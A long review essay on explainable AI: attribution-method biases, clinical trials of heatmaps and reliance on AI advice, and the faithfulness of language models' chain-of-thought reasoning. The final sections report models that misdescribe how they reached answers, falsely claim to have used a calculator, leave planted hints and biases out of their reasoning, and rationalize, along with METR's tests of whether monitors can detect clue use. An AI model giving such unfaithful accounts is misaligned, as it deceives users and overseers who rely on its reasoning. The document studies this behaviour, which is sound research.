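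Clark and colleagues tested attribution methods on photographs of cats and dogs with a faint watermark. In one training set, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark, so it helped to tell them apart. In a second, half of each had it, and in a third, none did. If attributions show what a model has learned, the watermark should stand out mainly for networks trained on the first set. These networks clearly relied on it, because their score on a standard measure of classification, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer indicated the animal.

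Yet all five methods highlighted the watermark whenever a test image contained it, regardless of how the network had been trained. The watermark's presence explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance assigned to that area, while the training set explained at most 3%. The maps resembled the output of an edge detector.

This is not clearly an error for the networks that had never seen a watermark, because the watermark did affect their outputs. Their score fell from 0.90 to 0.85 on test images where mostly dogs had it. The networks trained on the balanced set are stronger evidence, because their score hardly changed between the three kinds of test image. A developer looking for shortcuts would get the same warning from the maps whether or not the network relied on the watermark.

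For text, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained two language models, BERT and the newer ModernBERT, on meaningless sequences of 20 words or punctuation marks. They labelled the sequences at random, so no word or position could help predict the label. They then recorded which item each of six attribution methods ranked highest. No item was the right answer, so an unbiased method should rank each position first in about 5% of cases.

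The methods were clearly biased towards certain words and positions. On sequences of full stops and commas, ModernBERT's gradients strongly favoured the first position, while Integrated Gradients was more even across positions but favoured full stops over commas. The newer model was not generally less biased. Models with a strong bias towards certain words tended to have a weaker one towards positions, and vice versa. These patterns come partly from the models, since a network can acquire a bias towards the first position from its earlier training or its random starting weights. But the methods differed on the same trained model, so the model cannot be the only source.

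Kamp and colleagues also found, both here and on real sentences about causes and effects, that the method that differed most from the others was the most biased. This is some reason to distrust an outlier, although a majority of methods can share a bias. Chaszczewicz warns more generally that the method that does best on data with known answers may not do best on the real data of interest.

### From the model to the world

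Scientists often want to learn about a disease or a climate system, not about the model that predicts it. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that even a perfectly reliable model and a perfectly faithful explanation do not justify conclusions about the disease or climate system itself. A model is reliable if its predictions match what happens in the world, and an explanation is faithful if it matches the model, but neither property establishes that the model works the way the world does.

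Their simplest case is a study by DeGrave and colleagues of networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Saliency maps correctly showed that the networks relied partly on the markers that label the body's left or right side. Swapping these markers between images changed the output much more than swapping random patches. The markers predicted the diagnosis only because the positive and negative images came from different sources, and the networks did much worse on images from new hospitals.

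Testing at new hospitals would not expose every such error. Suppose sick patients are positioned differently from healthy ones in every dataset anyone can collect. A model that relies on the patient's position would then make the same predictions as one that detects the disease, and researchers could not use those data to determine which model detects the disease. They could distinguish the two by testing them on a sick patient positioned like a healthy one, but they would have to know enough about the disease and the procedure to arrange that case.

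A model that predicts the correct output for every possible input may still work differently from the system it models. For example, max(x₁, x₂) equals (x₁ + x₂ + |x₁ − x₂|)/2, so one program could compare the two numbers and another could evaluate this formula. Their outputs would always match, so perfect predictions cannot show which procedure a natural system uses, and a faithful account of either program describes only that program.

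One reply is to build known causes into the model, so that its structure has to match the world's. Oh and Jin accept that a faithful explanation could then describe the world correctly, but they say the knowledge would come from the model's designer. They still think explanations can suggest hypotheses for scientists to check against theory or by experiment. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) makes the stronger claim that post-hoc explanations can give justified scientific understanding even though they only approximate the model. The two positions are compatible if the justification includes the later checks. Where a researcher has only the model and its explanation, Oh and Jin have the better argument, because the researcher would have the same evidence if the hypothesis were false.

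### What a study should report

Much of the disagreement between methods comes from choices that readers never see. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, therefore propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use feature scores. It builds on five choices, not all of which apply to every method:

| Choice | What the study should state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What it means for a feature to be absent | SHAP |
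| Reference | What the input is compared with | Integrated Gradients |
| Path | How the calculation moves from the reference to the input | Integrated Gradients |
| Perturbation distribution | Which altered inputs count as nearby | LIME |
| Conservation rule | What quantity the method passes back through the network | LRP |

For the loan applicant, the checklist would require the lender to state the baseline behind the scores of +10 and −6, but would not tell the lender which baseline to use. Shanklin and colleagues ask that a study publish its exact test of faithfulness and also explain why that test suits its purpose. In the three-feature example, the study would state that deleted features were set to zero, and whether the ranking was meant to show what the output depended on or what was enough to produce it.

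## Clinicians who were shown explanations of AI advice

An explanation can pass tests of faithfulness and stability without helping anyone make a better decision. In medicine, an AI model usually gives advice and a clinician decides, so a clinician who sees that the advice has a poor basis should, in theory, reject it. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this on 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states, and found that heatmaps did little to protect them from a biased model.

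### Heatmaps for a biased model

The clinicians read case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, which included symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was a cause. They diagnosed two cases without AI, as a baseline, and six with AI advice.

Three of the six pieces of advice came from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased model. The biased models gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over, of heart failure to anyone with a body mass index of at least 30, or of COPD to anyone whose X-ray was blurry. Of the clinicians, 226 were randomly chosen to also see heatmaps of the X-rays, while the other 231 saw only the predictions. A heatmap that highlighted an area unrelated to the disease gave the clinician a reason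 to distrust the advice.

Baseline accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows the change from this baseline in percentage points.

| Advice | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Heatmaps reduced the harm from biased advice by about 2 points, which was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2 points). They may have undone more than half of the harm or made it slightly worse. Even at the top of that range, the clinicians would have done better without AI.

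Clinicians saw only three biased predictions, which gave them little chance to notice a pattern. The written cases also lacked the pressures and extra information of a real ward, and the experiment tested only one kind of explanation, heatmaps.

### Text explanations and bare probabilities

Accepting AI advice that is wrong is called over-reliance. Rejecting advice that is right is under-reliance, and an explanation can reduce one while increasing the other. If the AI is right in a share p of cases, people agree with it in a share a of those cases, and they find the correct answer in a share r of the cases where it is wrong, then

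accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × r.

In *The Persuasion Paradox*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured both shares. Their participants were university students, not clinicians, who solved visual puzzles, each a 3 × 3 grid with one panel missing. Each student saw an AI's answers to ten puzzles, six right and four wrong. One group of 20 also read an explanation written by a language model, while another 20 saw the probability that a model gave to each possible answer.

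| Support | Agreement when the AI was right | Recovery when it was wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |

With p = 0.6, the formula reproduces both accuracy figures. It also shows that the ranking depends on how often the AI is right. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right 90% of the time, their accuracy would be 77% with text explanations and 72% with probabilities. The two accuracies would be equal if the AI were right about 72% of the time.

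The recovery rates are less certain than they look. With 20 people and four wrong answers each, they represent about 13 and 30 recoveries out of 80. The first version of the paper gave p < .001 for the differences in recovery, but it reported the same test statistic for recovery and overall accuracy, so one of the two was probably wrong. The August 2026 revision gives p = .055 for the groups that received AI advice. Chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 5.5% of the time, just above the customary 5% limit. Cohen and colleagues also changed the title and dropped the claim that fluent explanations systematically increase reliance.

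The comparison is also limited because the answers and text explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the answers and probabilities came from a specialized image network, and Cohen and colleagues chose the ten puzzles separately for each group. The wrong answers shown to one group may therefore have been easier to spot.

Another of their experiments avoids this problem by following the same people through each step. Twenty-seven students answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation, which was either text or a heatmap. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%, while their confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, barely changed, going from 3.66 to 3.61. After the explanation, their confidence rose to 3.81, but their accuracy fell slightly to 48.8%. The sample is small, but the result shows why a rise in confidence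 is poor evidence that an explanation has helped.

### Correct advice that doctors reject

Under-reliance gets less attention than over-reliance but can do more harm when the AI is usually right. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) asked 125 radiologists, other physicians and medical trainees to look for bleeding inside the skull on 50 head CT scans. Each participant read every scan in three separate sessions: without AI, with the AI's answer, and with the answer plus annotations on the scan.

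Under-reliance lowered performance more than over-reliance did, and it was more common when participants were unsure. The annotations reduced under-reliance. They also improved performance and confidence, particularly on difficult scans that showed bleeding.

*The Lancet Digital Health* published the study in 2026. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the AI was right in 80% of cases, and that correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84 compared with no AI. With such advice, someone who would otherwise be right 80% of the time would be right about 88% of the time. This figure combines the effects of the advice and the annotations, and it excludes cases where the advice was wrong. The annotations did not save a significant amount of time because readers still had to check them.

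These results are consistent with the puzzle experiment. When an AI is right in 80% of cases, people receive four pieces of good advice for every piece of bad advice, so an explanation that makes them more willing to agree will often raise their average accuracy, even if it makes the AI's errors harder to catch.

### Ratings and performance

Most studies of clinicians are too small to settle whether explanations help. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies. About two-thirds had ten or fewer clinicians, and the review rated only eight as having a low risk of bias.

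Clinicians usually liked the explanations. Of the 22 studies that directly measured usefulness, 20 had positive results, as did 24 of the 33 that measured trust. But only six studies directly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from wrong advice, and only two of those found that they did. In a study of 27 ophthalmologists, participants often rated their understanding of the explanations higher than it actually was.

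Of 34 studies of diagnostic decisions, 23 reported a benefit. However, some of these studies compared explained AI advice with no AI, so the benefit may have come from the advice alone. For example, Ud Din and colleagues cite an experiment by Jin and colleagues as a positive result. In it, 35 neurosurgeons assessed 25 brain MRIs. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with the prediction plus a SmoothGrad saliency map. The prediction significantly improved accuracy, but adding the map brought no further significant improvement.

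Of the decisions that neurosurgeons changed because of the explanation, 31% were changes for the worse. If all 35 read all 25 scans, a gain of 0.8 percentage points is seven readings out of 875. About 18 changed answers would produce that gain if 69% of them went from wrong to right and the rest from right to wrong. So the average effect was probably small both because the maps rarely changed anyone's mind and because the changes often cancelled out.

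Other experiments also found little or no benefit from heatmaps and feature scores:

- Ten clinicians followed the AI's prediction in 86% of cases, including cases that the researchers had chosen because the AI was wrong. This was true for every explanation format, SHAP among them.
- In a study of mammograms with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, heatmaps did not reduce over-reliance, with or without added numbers. The researchers had designed these heatmaps by hand, so the result concerns how people use heatmaps rather than any particular method of computing them.
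- Forty-five emergency physicians received AI predictions with Grad-CAM heatmaps during their normal work on suspected COVID-19 and did not change their diagnoses.
- Among 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer, more detailed explanations led to lower accuracy than the simplest version of the advice.

One reason may be that doctors do not look more closely at an explanation when the AI's advice is unsafe. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* describes a simulated intensive care unit in which physicians examined six patients with sepsis, represented by a mannequin, and prescribed fluids and drugs to raise blood pressure. Some of the AI's recommendations were unsafe. Ud Din and colleagues report that the physicians paid no more visual attention to the explanations of unsafe advice than to those of safe advice.

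Changing the layout of an explanation can affect trust without affecting accuracy. Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, gave 22 physicians explanations of lung diagnoses as decision trees, flowcharts, tables or highlighted text. The physicians trusted highlighted text most and took longest with flowcharts, but their accuracy did not differ significantly between formats. But they were right in more than 95% of cases even when the AI was less reliable, which left little room for any format to improve accuracy.

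The wider literature is more favourable. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) found 53 studies in which explanations or displays of uncertainty were a prominent feature. These features improved interpretability and accuracy in 38 studies and caused harms such as over-reliance or extra mental effort in 22, so at least seven studies found both. Counting studies gives a small survey as much weight as a large experiment, so it cannot show the size of the average effect.

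### Shuffled explanations of insulin doses

Replacing an explanation with nonsense is a direct way to test whether clinicians use its content. He, Ying and colleagues (2026) did this in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, with a model that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. The model's explanations use an extension of the Shapley value to list the ten factors, including combinations of factors, that most affect the dose.

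In the main experiment by He and colleagues, which used correct explanations, eight clinicians chose doses for 40 patients. They chose first without AI, then with the recommended dose, and then with the dose and its explanation, waiting at least a week between steps. Their average error, measured against the choices of three experts, fell from 1.14 units to 1.01 and then 0.89. Their confidence, on a scale from 1 to 10, rose from 7.18 to 7.79 and then 8.49. The improvement in accuracy from adding the explanation was not significant, and some of it may have come from seeing the same patients again.

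For ten cases, He and colleagues then randomly rematched the factors with their effects but left the recommended dose unchanged. Experts confirmed that none of the resulting explanations made medical sense, and the clinicians were unaware of the change. The AI became less helpful and sometimes harmful, mainly for clinicians with one to three years of experience.

The clinicians must therefore have paid some attention to the explanations, since shuffling a list that nobody reads would change nothing. But He and colleagues measured benefit with a score that combines accuracy and confidence. This score does not distinguish a doctor who sensibly becomes less confident after reading a nonsensical explanation from one who mistakenly abandons a good dose.

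He and colleagues added penalties to the explanation method so that it would avoid statements that contradict medical knowledge, such as that rising blood sugar calls for less insulin. This raised the share of the experts' chosen factors that appeared in the explanation's top ten from 58.6% to 80.6%. The penalties made the explanations more plausible but possibly less faithful to the model, because they changed the explanation and left the model as it was. If the model did respond to blood sugar in the wrong way, the doctor would now be less likely to find out.

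### When the reader can check the explanation

Text explanations helped much more when Cohen and colleagues replaced the visual puzzles with ten questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was again right on six of ten. Students who read its explanations answered 72.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only its answers and 47.0% for those who saw probabilities. They also recovered from 47.5% of the AI's errors, more than any other group.

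A likely reason is that readers can check an explanation of a verbal argument against the passage in front of them, but to check a verbal explanation of a visual puzzle, they have to translate it back into shapes. However, the two experiments also differed in other ways, including the AI model. In the LSAT experiment, ChatGPT-5 stated its own probabilities, which were often very high for wrong answers, so students had little warning of errors. Cohen and colleagues accept that they cannot tell which difference mattered most.

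Separate experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues support the idea that checking has to be easy. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) reports that 731 people in five studies solved mazes with a simulated AI. The researchers concluded that people weigh the effort of checking an explanation against what they could gain by checking. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they were simpler than the task, and people also relied less on wrong advice when they could earn money for correct answers. An explanation as complicated as the problem saves no effort, so people tend to accept the AI's answer without checking.

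The annotations on the brain scans fit this pattern. An annotation shows a radiologist where to look for bleeding, and the radiologist can then check whether it is there. This helps even if the annotation does not accurately reflect how the model reached its result, because the radiologist uses it as evidence about the patient. A heatmap from a biased model is harder to use, because a doctor who sees a highlighted area of lung still does not know what the model detected there.

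Explanations in a specialist's own terms may also be easier to check. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) introduced a system that marks the features dermatologists already look for in a skin lesion. In an experiment with 116 clinicians, these explanations raised trust and confidence but not accuracy. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024) tested 76 dermatologists and found that they were more accurate with explanations than with predictions alone (p = 0.013). The gain was unrelated to their experience.

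People without medical training have less knowledge to check an explanation against. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025) compared 623 lay people with 153 primary care physicians. The lay people judged whether moles were cancerous, and the physicians listed possible diagnoses for skin conditions. The explanations were heatmaps, similar images or text from a language model.

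According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026), all three made the lay people more accurate, but largely because they deferred to an AI that was usually right. Text explanations raised the lay people's confidence even when the AI was wrong, and they often found vague reasons more convincing than specific ones. The physicians were better at resisting wrong advice and did best with no explanation.

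Even with evidence available, people may use an AI's explanations less often when the AI is wrong, which is when explanations matter most. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people judged factual claims with an AI's help and reported using its explanations in 55.5% of cases where it was right and 48.1% of cases where it was wrong. Some caught errors in the AI's logic by reading the explanation, while others found explanations of its uncertainty confusing.

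### Calibrated confidence and other alternatives

Instead of an explanation, a system can show people the probability that its answer is right. This helps only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are correct. The image network in Cohen and colleagues' puzzle experiment was not calibrated. It turned its score for each option into a probability with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results.

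A common correction, temperature scaling, divides all the scores by the same number before softmax turns them into probabilities. Without the correction, scores of 3 and 0 for two options become 95% and 5%. If the model is usually overconfident, developers might divide the scores by 2, which gives 82% and 18%. They choose the divisor that makes the probabilities best fit cases with known answers. The correction changes the model's confidence but not its answers, because the option that ranked first still ranks first.

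Confidence can also determine whether the AI or a physician makes the diagnosis. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* studied the diagnosis of acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure, from chest X-rays. The AI was often more accurate than physicians on X-rays they were unsure about, but less accurate than them when its own confidence was low. Having the AI read each X-ray first and pass uncertain ones to a physician worked better than using either alone.

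Cohen and colleagues calculated that a similar rule would have raised accuracy on their puzzles from 60.5% to 69.5%. The rule accepts the AI's answer if its probability is more than 10 percentage points above the runner-up's, and otherwise keeps the person's answer. They used the answers of the 20 students who had seen probabilities, so nobody has yet tested the rule on new people.

Calibration would not solve the problem that Jabbour and colleagues studied. Suppose a model is 90% confident about pneumonia in 1,000 patients and is right about 900 of them, so it is perfectly calibrated at this level. It could still be right about only 50 of the 100 patients over 80, if it is right about 850 of the other 900. A doctor with an 85-year-old patient would then see "90%" beside advice that is right only half the time for patients over 80. Developers can find this error by checking calibration separately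 for each age group, but only if they think to check age.

Other alternatives try to make clinicians compare possibilities before accepting an answer. Ud Din and colleagues describe an experiment with ten clinicians in which the system presented evidence for and against a diagnosis, and accuracy improved. In another, with 16 clinicians, the system showed similar past cases, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. Ud Din and colleagues consider such example-based methods more promising than heatmaps. But their strongest supporting study, with 118 participants, tested people without medical expertise and measured understanding, trust and satisfaction, ratings that often fail to predict performance.

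Explanations based on examples do not help every clinician either. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* describes ten sonographers who estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. The AI's predictions cut their average error from 23.5 days to 15.7. Adding explanations based on typical images reduced it to 14.3 days, but this further improvement was not significant, and some sonographers did worse with the explanations than without.

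A simpler change is to ask clinicians for their own diagnosis before they see the AI's. Xu and colleagues found that people relied more on the AI when they saw its explanation before forming their own view. However, clinicians who have already committed to a diagnosis may be slower to accept a correction, which could increase under-reliance.

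## Language models' explanations of their own answers

The students in the puzzle experiments read explanations from a language model, which can also explain its own answers when a user asks why. The reply is usually fluent, and fluent explanations can make people more confident without making them more accurate. The model produces the reply as it does all its text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, by calculating which tokens are likely to come next. This procedure does not guarantee that the explanation describes the calculation behind the answer. *Unreliable narrators* (2026), by the Canadian research institute Amii, compares a model's written reasoning to a reasonable description a tutor might give of how one could think through the problem.

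An explanation can affect a model's answer only if the model writes it before the answer. A chain of thought comes first, and the model processes it again when calculating each later token, so it can affect the answer. Developers train "reasoning models" to write a long chain of thought before they answer. However, *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) points out that this reasoning may not affect the answer, because the conclusion may already be settled before the model writes any of it.

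Researchers often overlook this. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) found that about a quarter of the papers it sampled treated chains of thought as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 did.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

When a language model explains how it reached an answer, it can describe a method quite different from the one it used. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced the activations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model, as it added 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths. One estimated the total at about 92. The other worked out only the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer. When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and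 then adding the tens.

The model's reply would help a child learn addition, but it would mislead a developer who wants to know where the model will go wrong. The developer would look for mistakes in carrying, but with the method the researchers found, a bad estimate would give an answer such as 85 or 105, with the right last digit.

Other models don't seem to use the schoolbook method either. Kantamneni and Tegmark's *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix. The paper proposes that the models add by combining positions on the helix, roughly as one adds hours on a clock face.

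The Anthropic researchers also traced some of Claude 3.5 Haiku's chains of thought. In a problem that required the square root of 0.64, the model calculated the root as its text described. In one that required the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot calculate directly, it wrote that it had used a calculator. It had no calculator, and the tracing suggested that it had guessed. When the user proposed an answer to a problem of this kind, the model worked backwards from that answer to find steps that would lead to it. So the same model can write faithful and unfaithful reasoning, and the two can look equally competent. But tracing is laborious and captures only part of the computation.

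### The hint experiment

Most studies therefore look at outputs instead, by planting a known influence in the question and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. By this measure, the reasoning of current models is often incomplete. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 reasoning models whose weights are public. When a hint changed the answer, the chain of thought acknowledged it in 39.7% of cases for the worst model and 89.9% for the best. The experiment has four steps:

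1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, for example B.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to another option, such as a remark that a professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep the case only if the answer switches to C.
4. Count how many of the chains of thought in these cases mention the hint.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. According to Young, they biased questions by suggesting an answer or by giving examples in which the position of the correct option followed a pattern. The models' answers shifted, but their reasoning did not mention the cause. These were ordinary language models rather than reasoning models, and ordinary models still do badly on such tests. *Inference-Time-Compute: More Faithful? A Research Note* found that models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mentioned the cues that influenced them at rates often close to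 0%, while two reasoning models did much better.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic designed the version of the hint test that most later studies copy. It uses six types of hint and takes its exam questions from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. According to Young, they found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged hints that had influenced the answer in 25% of cases, and DeepSeek-R1's did so in 39%.

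Some answers switch to the hinted option by chance, so there is no influence from the hint for the reasoning to acknowledge. Chen and colleagues correct for this by assuming that chance switches are spread evenly over the options. Suppose a model answers B to 100 four-option questions, and a hint pointing to C is then added to each. With the hint, 20 answers switch to C, 4 to A and 4 to D. About 4 of the switches to C were probably chance, which leaves 16 that the hint caused. If the reasoning mentions the hint in 8 of the switches to C, the corrected acknowledgment rate is 8/16, or 50%, instead of 8/20, or 40%.

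### How the rate depends on the hint and the judge

Young used 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. Five types of hint added text to the question, and these changed the answer in 10,276 cases, about a third of the time. Young classified the reasoning in two ways. The first used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The second counted reasoning as faithful if it contained certain key phrases, such as "professor said", and used three other language models to judge the rest.

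| Hint | What the model reads | Claude Sonnet 4 | Key phrases, then three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | It chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | A tag attached to the question lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Grader | The automatic grading system expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
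| Unethical | Someone got this answer by unauthorized access | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | | 69.7% | 82.6% |

Young concludes that models are least open about the consistency and sycophancy hints, which apply social pressure. The table supports this only when Claude Sonnet 4 is the judge. When key phrases are used instead, sycophancy hints have the highest faithfulness rate of any hint type. This is probably because the reasoning often mentions the professor but then argues for the answer on other grounds, which the key-phrase method counts as faithful and Claude Sonnet 4 does not. The ranking of models also depends on the method, with Qwen3.5-27B first by key phrases and seventh when Claude Sonnet 4 is the judge.

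A keyword count also found words referring to the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young takes this as a sign that models "systematically suppress" acknowledgement of the hint. The figures don't establish suppression, because final answers are normally short and nobody had asked the models for their sources. Still, someone who sees only the final answers would miss most of the references to the hint.

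Redwood Research's *Hint-Based CoT Faithfulness Evals Still Mostly Work* (2026) extended the experiment to commercial models. Anthropic had largely given up on the test, writing in the documents for several of its models that they followed hints too rarely for the results to mean much. Redwood Research reran it on 30 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, and found that all of them still followed some wrong hints. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched to a wrong option marked with a black square on 24% of the questions that counted. The GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints more often than most and rarely mentioned them. But OpenAI, Google and, for its newer models, Anthropic release only summaries of the reasoning, which may leave out hints that the full text mentions.

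All 30 models acknowledged relying on wrong hints more often than correct ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Part of this gap comes from the design, because a correct hint counts only on questions the model first got wrong, and models sometimes get these right on a second attempt without help. When Redwood Research removed questions that a model answered correctly at least once in five attempts without a hint, the gap fell to 19 points but persisted for every model. Young cites a similar result from Cornish and Rogers, who gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles. In its reasoning, the model acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints and fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. Rates measured with wrong hints, including Young's, may therefore overestimate how often models acknowledge cues that lead them to the right answer.

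It would be premature to conclude from the higher rates of 2026 that chains of thought have become more faithful, because the rates also depend on how faithfulness is tested. For DeepSeek-R1, Chen and colleagues reported a rate of 39% and Young reported 74.8%, but Young's hints were more explicit, and the model behind the online service may have changed. The rate also depends on which model is used as the judge. Redwood Research used Claude 3 Opus, a model from 2024, and the much newer Claude Opus 4.8 to judge the same transcripts. The newer judge gave a far higher rate, while the older one came close to the figure of Chen and colleagues. Nobody has a set of correct labels that would show which judge is right.

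The rate also doesn't measure how often a model follows hints. In Young's study, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-27B had similar rates, 73.1% and 68.3%. But Qwen switched to the hinted answer 44.6% of the time and MiniMax only 20.2%, so Qwen was more than twice as likely to follow a hint without acknowledging it.

The test detects only whether the reasoning leaves out the hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that some of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness, since reasoning can omit the hint and still describe other steps correctly. But that omission may be all that matters to someone checking whether a decision depended on something improper. The test also passes reasoning that mentions the hint, even if everything else in it is invented.

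### Contradictions without planted hints

Planted hints are artificial, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions. The researchers asked 15 models 4,834 pairs of questions such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", where exactly one answer in each pair should be yes.

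Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, was asked 200 times whether the Ajay River in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina. It answered no 198 times, reasoning in one attempt that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. It should therefore have answered yes when asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, but it answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. In one of these, it argued that "south of" has no meaningful sense for places on different continents. Each argument looks acceptable alone, and only comparing them shows that the model did not apply a consistent rule.

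To exclude random errors, Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model was right at least 50 percentage points more often on one version than on the other. The model also had to lean towards yes or no on that type of question, and its errors had to be in the same direction. The share of unfaithful pairs was 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning.

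The reasoning may be a rationalization of an answer the model was already inclined to give. Alternatively, a change in wording may make the model recall different facts, and reasoning from those facts may actually produce a different answer. Arcuschin and colleagues favour rationalization, partly because probes could detect some of the model's inclination in its activations before the reasoning began, but they say they have not settled the direction of causation. The low rates for the better models are only moderately reassuring, since a model that consistently applied the same unmentioned preference would never contradict itself.

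*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) examined cases in which a model gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions. The reasoning steps accompanying opposite answers were 96% as similar to each other as those accompanying matching answers. Only GPT-4o's reasoning changed significantly along with its answer. This suggests that the steps often did not determine the answer, although two nearly identical texts can differ in a single number that does.

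Preferences that language models don't mention in their reasoning also affect their decisions about people. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had language models propose factors that might sway loan, hiring and admissions decisions. For each factor, they created pairs of applications that differed only in that factor. They reported a factor if it shifted decisions significantly and was mentioned in the reasoning for at most 30% of the pairs where the decision changed.

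In one test with 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate was 3.7 percentage points higher, or about 92 more approvals, when a sentence linked the applicant to a minority religion. When the two versions of an application received different decisions, the model's reasoning cited religion only 12.4% of the time. For one application, it treated the debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one version but judged in the other that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Some decisions may have changed at random, and in those cases religion had no influence to report. But random changes should cancel out over many pairs, so they cannot explain the overall shift.

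### Tasks that are too hard without written reasoning

*The Case for CoT Unfaithfulness Is Overstated* accepts that chains of thought do not always reflect how a model solved a problem, but argues that people draw much broader conclusions from this than are justified. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, tested a similar objection experimentally in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (August 2025).

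A language model runs its input through all its layers once for each token it writes. One pass is enough to process a hint such as "the answer is C", so writing about the hint doesn't help the model. If a hint takes several steps to decode, the model has to write down intermediate results, which should be visible in its reasoning.

METR wrote 131 clues, from trivial to complex. One gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. The questions were mathematics problems with whole-number answers, which are hard to guess. METR used only problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts without a clue, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue. METR counted a clue as requiring a chain of thought if the model gave the clue's solution a probability of 1% or less when it had to answer immediately.

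METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B with complex clues. It found only three runs out of 21,272 in which the reasoning plausibly neither showed the steps for using the clue nor mentioned it. This standard is looser than the usual one, because reasoning that shows the steps passes even if it misstates where they came from. For example, if the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", a model can multiply 8 by 2, add 7, say the instructions came from a dream, and still pass. When METR required the reasoning to mention the clue, the models did not do so reliably, even with complex clues.

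METR then gave another model, OpenAI's o3, the problem and the solver's reasoning, but not the clue, and had it judge whether the solver had used one. o3 correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and 96.2% of those that did not. It did almost as well on trivial clues, where the reasoning was often unfaithful. Suddenly producing the answer to a problem it was failing to solve shows that the solver used a clue, even if its written explanation is false.

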